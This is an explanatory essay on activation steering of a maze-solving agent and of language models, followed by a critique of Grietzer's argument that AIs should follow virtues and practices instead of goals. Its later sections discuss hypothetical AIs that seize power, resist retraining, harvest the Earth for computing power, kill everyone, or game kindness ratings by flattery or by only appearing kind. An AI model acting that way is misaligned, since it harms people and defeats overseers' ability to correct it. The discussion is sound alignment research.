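Turner suspected that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. The team set one activation, in channel 55, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that lined up with the edited activation. This is called retargeting, or editing activations so that the agent heads for a square the experimenter chooses.

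The edited value of 5.5 is about nine times what cheese normally produces. The team tuned it by hand on a single maze. The edit still worked in other mazes, though more reliably for targets in the upper right.

Mini and colleagues measured success with a normalised path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step. For a path of *t* steps, they multiplied these probabilities and took the *t*-th root. If a path has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the agent has a 0.36 chance of walking it without a mistake, and the path scores the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable, because a path with probability 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 whatever its length.

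The team removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and averaged the scores. On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. The difference compounds along a path. If every step had these probabilities, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. It would reach the target more often than that, since it can recover from a wrong step.

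Retargeting worked less well for squares farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner. When the team edited the seven most effective channels, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on this route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. The edited network still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance. In the comments on the first post, Turner guessed that in the largest mazes he could send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%, but he had not measured either rate.

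Some of these failures are to be expected, because the agent often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner. But moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms, which they had not found. Moving the real cheese changes the input picture, which affects every part of the network that responds to cheese, while the edits change only the chosen channels. The edits may also work less well because a single high number is a poor substitute for the pattern that real cheese produces, even within the right channels.

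### A belief or a motivation?

The team described their edits as changing the agent's goals. In the comments, a reader named CatGoddess asked why they described channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. The channel changes exactly when the cheese moves, as a belief about its location should.

Grietzer replied that several channels encode the location, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages going for the cheese under slightly different conditions. He suggested thinking of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to its computation. Turner added that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. By that definition, a record of the cheese's location is part of the motivation. He also argued that any motivation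 must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own.

The experiments mostly support CatGoddess's description of the channel. A stronger motivation should make the agent more likely to pursue cheese it already detects, but adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. Grietzer himself explains that vector in terms of perception. Retargeting also seems to leave the agent's priorities unchanged, since targets, like real cheese, attract it less when they are far from the corner.

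Some evidence supports a further claim in Grietzer's reply, about how later layers use the channels. Mini and colleagues found that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 steered the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Mini also found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. But the team acknowledged they did not yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses any of these channels, so the gates remain a hypothesis.

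Another commenter proposed looking for where planning begins by finding the layer at which subtracting the cheese stops hiding it from the network. Subtraction would certainly work on the picture itself, and it should work at any layer where the network is still decoding the picture. Planning probably begins no later than the last convolutional layer, where *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found the channels that indicate which way to go.

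CatGoddess accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, we may have no reliable way to predict which change of belief will make it put the red balls in the blue basket, for example. Turner agreed, and was more interested in learning how training produces motivations than in controlling advanced AI by retargeting it.

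A later project from the same training programme gives reason for similar caution. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports that researchers could at least partly retarget the reflexes of a small agent in an open-ended game, but that the agent had no long-term reasoning towards a goal that they could retarget.

### Steering after the maze experiments

Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already used steering vectors on language models in 2022, for instance to change the style of a sentence, and the maze team credit that work. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues had made a game-playing agent blind to particular objects with small edits to its network. They found those edits by optimisation, while the maze team designed theirs by hand.

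Based on the cheese vector, Turner conjectured that similarly simple methods could deeply change properties of language models that matter for alignment, without retraining. For example, he proposed that one might compute a "niceness vector" from the difference between a prompt that leads to nice replies and one that doesn't, then add it to later runs. He gave a 60% probability that such methods could quickly remove or modify a language model's values, lowered it to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% after further results.

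In May 2023 Turner and several colleagues reported success with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. Adding the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate" made the model continue a hateful opening affectionately. A year later Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which holding one internal feature at a high value made the model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. That edit is more like the change to channel 55 than like the cheese vector. Turner returned to the comments on the maze post to claim credit for foreseeing the importance of such methods.

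Later results were more mixed. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2025) found that putting the request in the prompt steered two of Google's Gemma models better than any method of editing activations that they tested. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) reduced traits such as sycophancy by subtracting vectors from a model's activations, but this could also make the model less capable. Turner was right that simple differences of activations can change a language model's behaviour. These results don't establish the stronger part of his conjecture, that they can change it deeply, because a model can behave differently on the tested prompts while the causes of the unwanted behaviour remain.

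Researchers can't assume that other agents have channels devoted to a single goal, as the maze network does. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The same channels responded to all of these targets, at different levels of activation. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, but adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Steering vectors like those from the cheese experiments worked much less well. The student tested only one game and mostly one saved copy of the network.

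## The argument that rational AIs should follow practices instead of goals

In the maze project, Grietzer tried to work out what a trained network was pursuing. Three years later, in *After Orthogonality* (2026), he argued that a rational AI should not pursue goals at all. The long essay appeared in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, and builds on his short 2023 post *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*.

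The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want nothing but paperclips. Grietzer accepts that single-minded optimisers may well be a natural kind of agent. He rejects the assumption that every rational agent has a final goal and picks whatever means serve it best. His argument runs roughly as follows:

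1. Human flourishing consists largely of rational activities, such as doing mathematics, making art and being a friend.
2. People reason within these activities about how to take part in them excellently, and serve no goal outside them.
3. This works because excellent acts in such activities tend to bring about more excellent acts.
4. An AI that treats the activities as quantities to maximise reasons in the wrong form to support them.
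5. Virtues such as kindness and honesty have the same structure, and apply to everything an agent does.
6. Training and selection tend to preserve this structure, which makes it a feasible and fairly safe target for alignment.

### Goals and practices

Grietzer opposes a kind of reasoning he calls consequentialist. A consequentialist agent, in his sense, judges outcomes separately from the means of reaching them, and usually chooses what to do by the value of the outcome. For each available act, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the act with the highest total. If two complete histories of the world differ only in that a researcher lies in one of them, a consequentialist researcher gives both nearly the same value.

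The definition has to be this specific because any behaviour counts as pursuing some goal if you assign a value of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The claim that rational people have no goals therefore applies only to goals in this specific sense. A rational mathematician may still badly want to prove a theorem, as long as she doesn't value the result in isolation from the mathematics that leads to it.

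Grietzer replaces goals with practices, which are networks of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that develop and promote themselves. He adapts the word from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. According to The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, MacIntyre's practices have internal standards of excellence and distinctive goods that practitioners themselves must understand and judge. Grietzer calls deliberation that promotes a practice by acting excellently within it "eudaimonic rationality", after eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for an active, flourishing life. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly", so art, for example, is the artistic promotion of art.

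Grietzer reaches the formula through a puzzle about the good life. Friends talk openly partly to become closer. If the talking were good only in itself, it would be a ritual, and it wouldn't matter whether the friendship deepened. But if it were good only as a means, the good of friendship would have to lie somewhere else, and it isn't obvious where. His solution is that the conversation is part of the friendship, as a note is part of a melody. Someone who fakes confidences to make another person feel close may produce the feeling, but isn't promoting friendship in a friendly way.

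### Terence Tao on good mathematics

Grietzer's main example is mathematics. In a 2007 essay, the mathematician Terence Tao listed many things that can make mathematics good, such as elegance, clarity and strong theorems. He noticed that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in the others. The best work, he wrote, is part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and prompting later ones. Mathematicians have a hard-to-define sense that such work is "on to something".

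A consequentialist could split this account into a list of things worth having and a theory about which work produces more of them, so that being part of a great story would matter only as a means. Tao instead tentatively conjectured that the separate qualities all reflect one universal quality of good mathematics. Grietzer generalises this way of thinking. He counts the discovery that freedom reliably brings comfort and health as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, whereas consequentialists tend to suspect that freedom is only a means to them. He thinks people already argue his way when they defend research in quantum physics by mentioning its technological applications, without meaning that the physics has no other worth.

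That is a convincing description of how people argue, but it is too weak a test of value on its own, because bad things also sustain one another. Corruption puts people in office who make more corruption possible. Grietzer regards self-promotion as necessary but not sufficient for excellence, and he concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves. The difference between mathematics and corruption must therefore come largely from simpler qualities, such as clarity, that people value before they know what causes what.

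Grietzer draws what he calls the material efficacy condition from Tao's account. It requires that excellent actions within a practice also be roughly the best actions within it for bringing about future excellence. Robbing a bank to endow an institute might do more for mathematics than any theorem, but it doesn't count because it isn't part of the practice. Grietzer uses a joke to show why the match is only rough. If a billionaire promised mathematics 100 billion dollars on condition that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the division would be the most useful mathematics available, though far from the most excellent.

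Whether a practice meets the condition is partly an empirical question, and Grietzer's evidence for mathematics is one mathematician's testimony. A more ordinary exception would be a gifted researcher who might do more for her field by writing a textbook than by proving her best theorem. Grietzer could plausibly reply that a great textbook is excellent mathematics. But if every useful act counts as excellent, the condition is trivially true, and he insists that it isn't.

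Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, doubts that agents of this kind would do the hardest work. When a reader recommended Grietzer's formula in the comments on Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes replied that people who accomplish difficult and novel things tend to care directly about the result. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He expected whoever solved it to be intensely curious about why it is true, or eager for fame.

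Curiosity of that sort fits Grietzer's picture of mathematics. Byrnes's other example, climate activism, is harder for Grietzer to account for, because a stable climate would be just as welcome if it came about without any activism. Byrnes is not firmly committed to his opinion. He thinks the obvious plan is to give an AI both kinds of motive, but he is unsure it would work.

### Scientists who lie for the truth

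Grietzer sees a "type mismatch" between human flourishing and consequentialist optimisation. He explains it by comparing two scientific communities. In one, scientists spread their beliefs mainly by submitting research to scientific institutions. In the other, they also use fraud, threats, bribery and slander. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* for the conclusion that scientists devoted to maximising truth would predictably end up like the second community.

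Suppose ten scientists each have a theory about a different question, and each is 90% sure of it. If their confidence is well judged, about one theory is wrong. Colleagues could find the mistake if all ten published honest data, but if they all fabricate data to win acceptance, the evidence for the false theory will look as good as the evidence for the others. In Grietzer's view, trying to do excellent work filters the ways people influence a practice's future. The practice as a whole then selects among their contributions, so its direction doesn't depend on any one person's theory of where it should go.

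Grietzer anticipates the reply that a sophisticated consequentialist would notice this and stay honest for the sake of the results, and answers that the quantity such an agent wants to maximise loses its meaning outside the practice. Suppose Aristotle's work is the greatest achievement in philosophy. Should we fill the universe with separate civilisations designed to reproduce classical Greek thought? Would the second be worth as much as the first? Grietzer thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, and that someone trying to write good philosophy never has to ask them. At most, she has to compare ways philosophy might develop from here.

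In a footnote to the Gradient essay, Grietzer grants that some utility function could describe eudaimonic deliberation, but he says it would look unnatural and refer to complex relations between actions and outcomes. His point about philosophy helps less when an AI has to divide a budget between mathematics and hospitals, because it must then compare the practices from the outside. Grietzer recognises this, and he treats how to support practices, including how to share scarce resources among them, as the fundamental question for alignment.

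### An AI mathematician that wants more computers

Suppose engineers train an AI to promote mathematics mathematically. Grietzer argues that it would want to influence the future only by contributing excellent mathematical work. But many actions could count as steps in that work. A human mathematician might pick up a pen, take the bus to her office or even buy amphetamines. An AI might open a programming console, search the web for papers or, in the worst case, harvest the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks there are natural boundaries here but admits that they are hard to locate.

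His answer begins with support practices, which are complementary activities such as raising money, maintaining a workplace or coaching. Each has standards for how a helper should treat the practice it serves. A good couples therapist, for example, works closely with a relationship without becoming part of it. But a therapist AI serving a couple on Mars could still harvest the Earth to become a better therapist for them, and the standards of couples therapy don't obviously protect anyone outside the marriage.

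Grietzer therefore adds general virtues, which he calls adverbial practices because they govern how an agent does everything else: "carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully, honestly, sensitively". Safety then depends less on the best-developed part of his argument. In mathematics, he writes, what agents do depends mostly on the structure of the subject, provided they stay within it. Kindness has no subject of its own, so more depends on how the agent makes decisions.

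### A decision rule for kindness

Grietzer first proposed such a rule in 2023, in the language of shard theory, as a description of one learned influence on an agent's decisions. In 2026 he applied it to the agent as a whole. Each possible act has a kindness rating, and the agent chooses the act with the highest sum of two utilities. The first depends on the act's rating and has a fixed maximum. The second depends on how much kindness the agent expects from its later acts and has a smaller maximum.

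One example is an AI that cares for a patient. The maximums of 10 and 3, the minimum of 0 for both, and the scores below are all invented.

| Act | Kindness now | Expected future kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend part of the visit learning what the patient needs | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Spend the whole visit comforting the patient | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Rob the patient to pay for helping thousands of others | 2 | 3 | 5 |

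The AI gives up half a point of kindness now to be kinder later, but it refuses the robbery even though it would earn the highest possible score for the future.

The future can add at most 3 points, so no promise of later kindness can make up for an act that is more than 3 points less kind than an available alternative. Without that limit, the robbery might score 2 for the present and 60 for the future, and win. But the rule doesn't ban the robbery outright. If the only alternative scored 4 for the present and 0.5 for the future, the AI would rob the patient, because the robbery would score 5 and the alternative 4.5.

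Grietzer expects agents to face few hard choices between being kind now and promoting kindness later. His version of the material efficacy condition for virtues requires that there almost always be acts that are very kind and also strongly promote kindness.

The rule doesn't specify who or what scores kindness. In an appendix, Grietzer suggests using a reward model, a network that rates an AI's acts during training, probably built from a language model. The trained AI would then become the basis for a new reward model. Human experts would have to judge the new model a better guide to kindness than the old one, and the cycle would repeat. If the reward model rates flattery as kindness, the AI will promote flattery by flattering people, and no choice of bounds will prevent it.

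A commenter on the 2023 post called the idea "meaningless, or tautological" and predicted circular arguments. Grietzer pointed to the decision rule and to his requirement that acts with more of a virtue reliably lead to more of it later. His reply answers the charge of circularity, because the rule computes a choice from ratings it takes as given, but it leaves kindness undefined.

### Would training preserve the virtues?

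Grietzer argues that an agent that promotes x x-ingly (kindness kindly, for example) is more stable than one that simply maximises x. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has just succeeded, and selection favours whatever spreads. When a kind act leads to more kindness, its success also strengthens the habit of acting kindly. A maximiser that reaches a good end by harsh means risks becoming harsher, so it has to foresee and contain that side effect.

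He applies the same reasoning to rogue subroutines, parts of an agent that at first serve its goal and gradually distort it or take over. For example, a pro-democracy government might create a secret police to kill anti-democratic agitators, and increase its funding whenever it convincingly reports finding one. The police may come to distort the government's aims. If the government instead promotes democracy democratically, the police are held to the same standard as the government. Training could likewise reinforce kindness in every subroutine of a kind agent, and in the subroutines of those subroutines.

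The story also exposes a weakness in the proposal. The government paid for convincing reports whether or not the agitators were real, and a subroutine could likewise earn a high kindness rating by only looking kind. To prevent this, the ratings would have to detect kindness in a network's hidden computations, and Grietzer doesn't explain how they could.

He does set out conditions that a virtue must meet for training to work:

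- Reinforcing kind acts has to make the AI kinder in new situations.
- Kind acts have to build up resources for further kindness that roughly make up for the power the agent forgoes. An aspiring actor could become President of the United States first and have great directors show interest straight away. But starting in a regional theatre also works, because good acting attracts better directors, who make the actor better still.
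- The AI must be able to keep improving at useful tasks without becoming less kind. The most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a nice one can go on learning effective techniques that are also nice.

Even if a virtue meets such conditions, ordinary training might not produce an agent that follows the two-part rule. Grietzer was agnostic about this in 2023, but he had some hope because many central human values meet the conditions and seem to have that two-part form.

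One reader of the 2026 essay objected that what is natural for humans may not be natural for machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If machines have an excellence of their own, someone has to show that it would resemble human virtue. The objection has force because "natural", in Grietzer's sense, includes how easily a system can learn something and how well training can target it, and human history is weak evidence about either in machines. Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human virtues more easily than other machines would, but only experiments can settle that.

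The same reader thought Grietzer contradicted himself by warning against overriding a practice's own methods with an outside theory of what would be best, yet recommending that human virtues be imposed on machines from outside. This objection is weaker, because the lying scientists undermine a practice that already works, whereas an untrained network has no practice to undermine. Teaching it honesty is more like bringing up a child. The objection would become serious if AI systems developed practices of their own, which Grietzer allows could happen.

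Grietzer reports no experiments in the essay. In *virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, a funding proposal on Manifund, he planned to spend three to four months working out the claims in detail, starting to test them, and turning them into guidelines for the later stages of training language models.

### Corrigibility and transparency

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and transparent if it is open about what it is doing and why. Grietzer thinks both properties cause problems when an AI treats them as goals. An AI that wanted to maximise its lifetime corrigibility would have a reason to seize power, because people might otherwise retrain it to be less corrigible. In a footnote to the Gradient essay, he imagines an AI that has to trade such values off against each other when dealing with humans, so it kills everyone and creates beings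 that don't require these trade-offs.

Many researchers suspect that an advanced AI would work around rules such as "never lie" or get rid of them. Even an AI that obeyed this rule might not be transparent, since it could avoid lying by keeping quiet.

A practice of transparency means being open now and cultivating one's future openness, without deceiving anyone for the sake of more openness later. The two-part rule also works in the case where the maximiser fails. Suppose developers want to retrain a corrigible AI to be less corrigible. With the same invented bounds, accepting the change scores 10 for the present and 0 for the future, while resisting scores 1 and 3, so the AI accepts by 10 points to 4.

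The result is less clear if the AI is also kind and the developers want to make it cruel, because accepting the change would be corrigible but might be less kind than resisting it. Grietzer wrote in 2023 that an AI's virtues would need to be in harmony with one another and with the training that makes it capable. In 2026 he deferred the question of how the virtues fit together.

Byrnes's post raises a more basic problem. He guesses that corrigibility, helpfulness and manipulation have no precise definitions that would be useful for alignment, because people understand them through an intuition that free will has no causes. Good advice and manipulation both change what a person wants, and an AI that could predict such changes in detail might see no real difference between them. If it disliked manipulation but also wanted paperclips, it could gradually shift people's norms towards paperclips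 and regard this as helpful advice. Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical brain-like AI and declines to comment on language models. If he is right about such an AI, ratings of its corrigibility may not carry over to new situations, and Grietzer's conditions for training require that they do.

Some of Byrnes's commenters thought corrigibility was more natural than that. One argued that a general intelligence has to split problems into subproblems, and that the parts working on them must not overwrite one another's aims, so some form of corrigibility should arise inside any such system. This resembles Grietzer's idea of a virtue that holds at every level of an agent. Byrnes replied that human minds aren't divided into modules so literally, and that people keep the larger aim in the background while they work on a smaller one.

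Another commenter defined deception without mentioning free will, as one agent spreading falsehoods or partial truths and another acting on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver. A reward model could use that definition to rate honesty. The definition helps less with Byrnes's hardest cases, in which an AI changes what people want by telling them things that are true.
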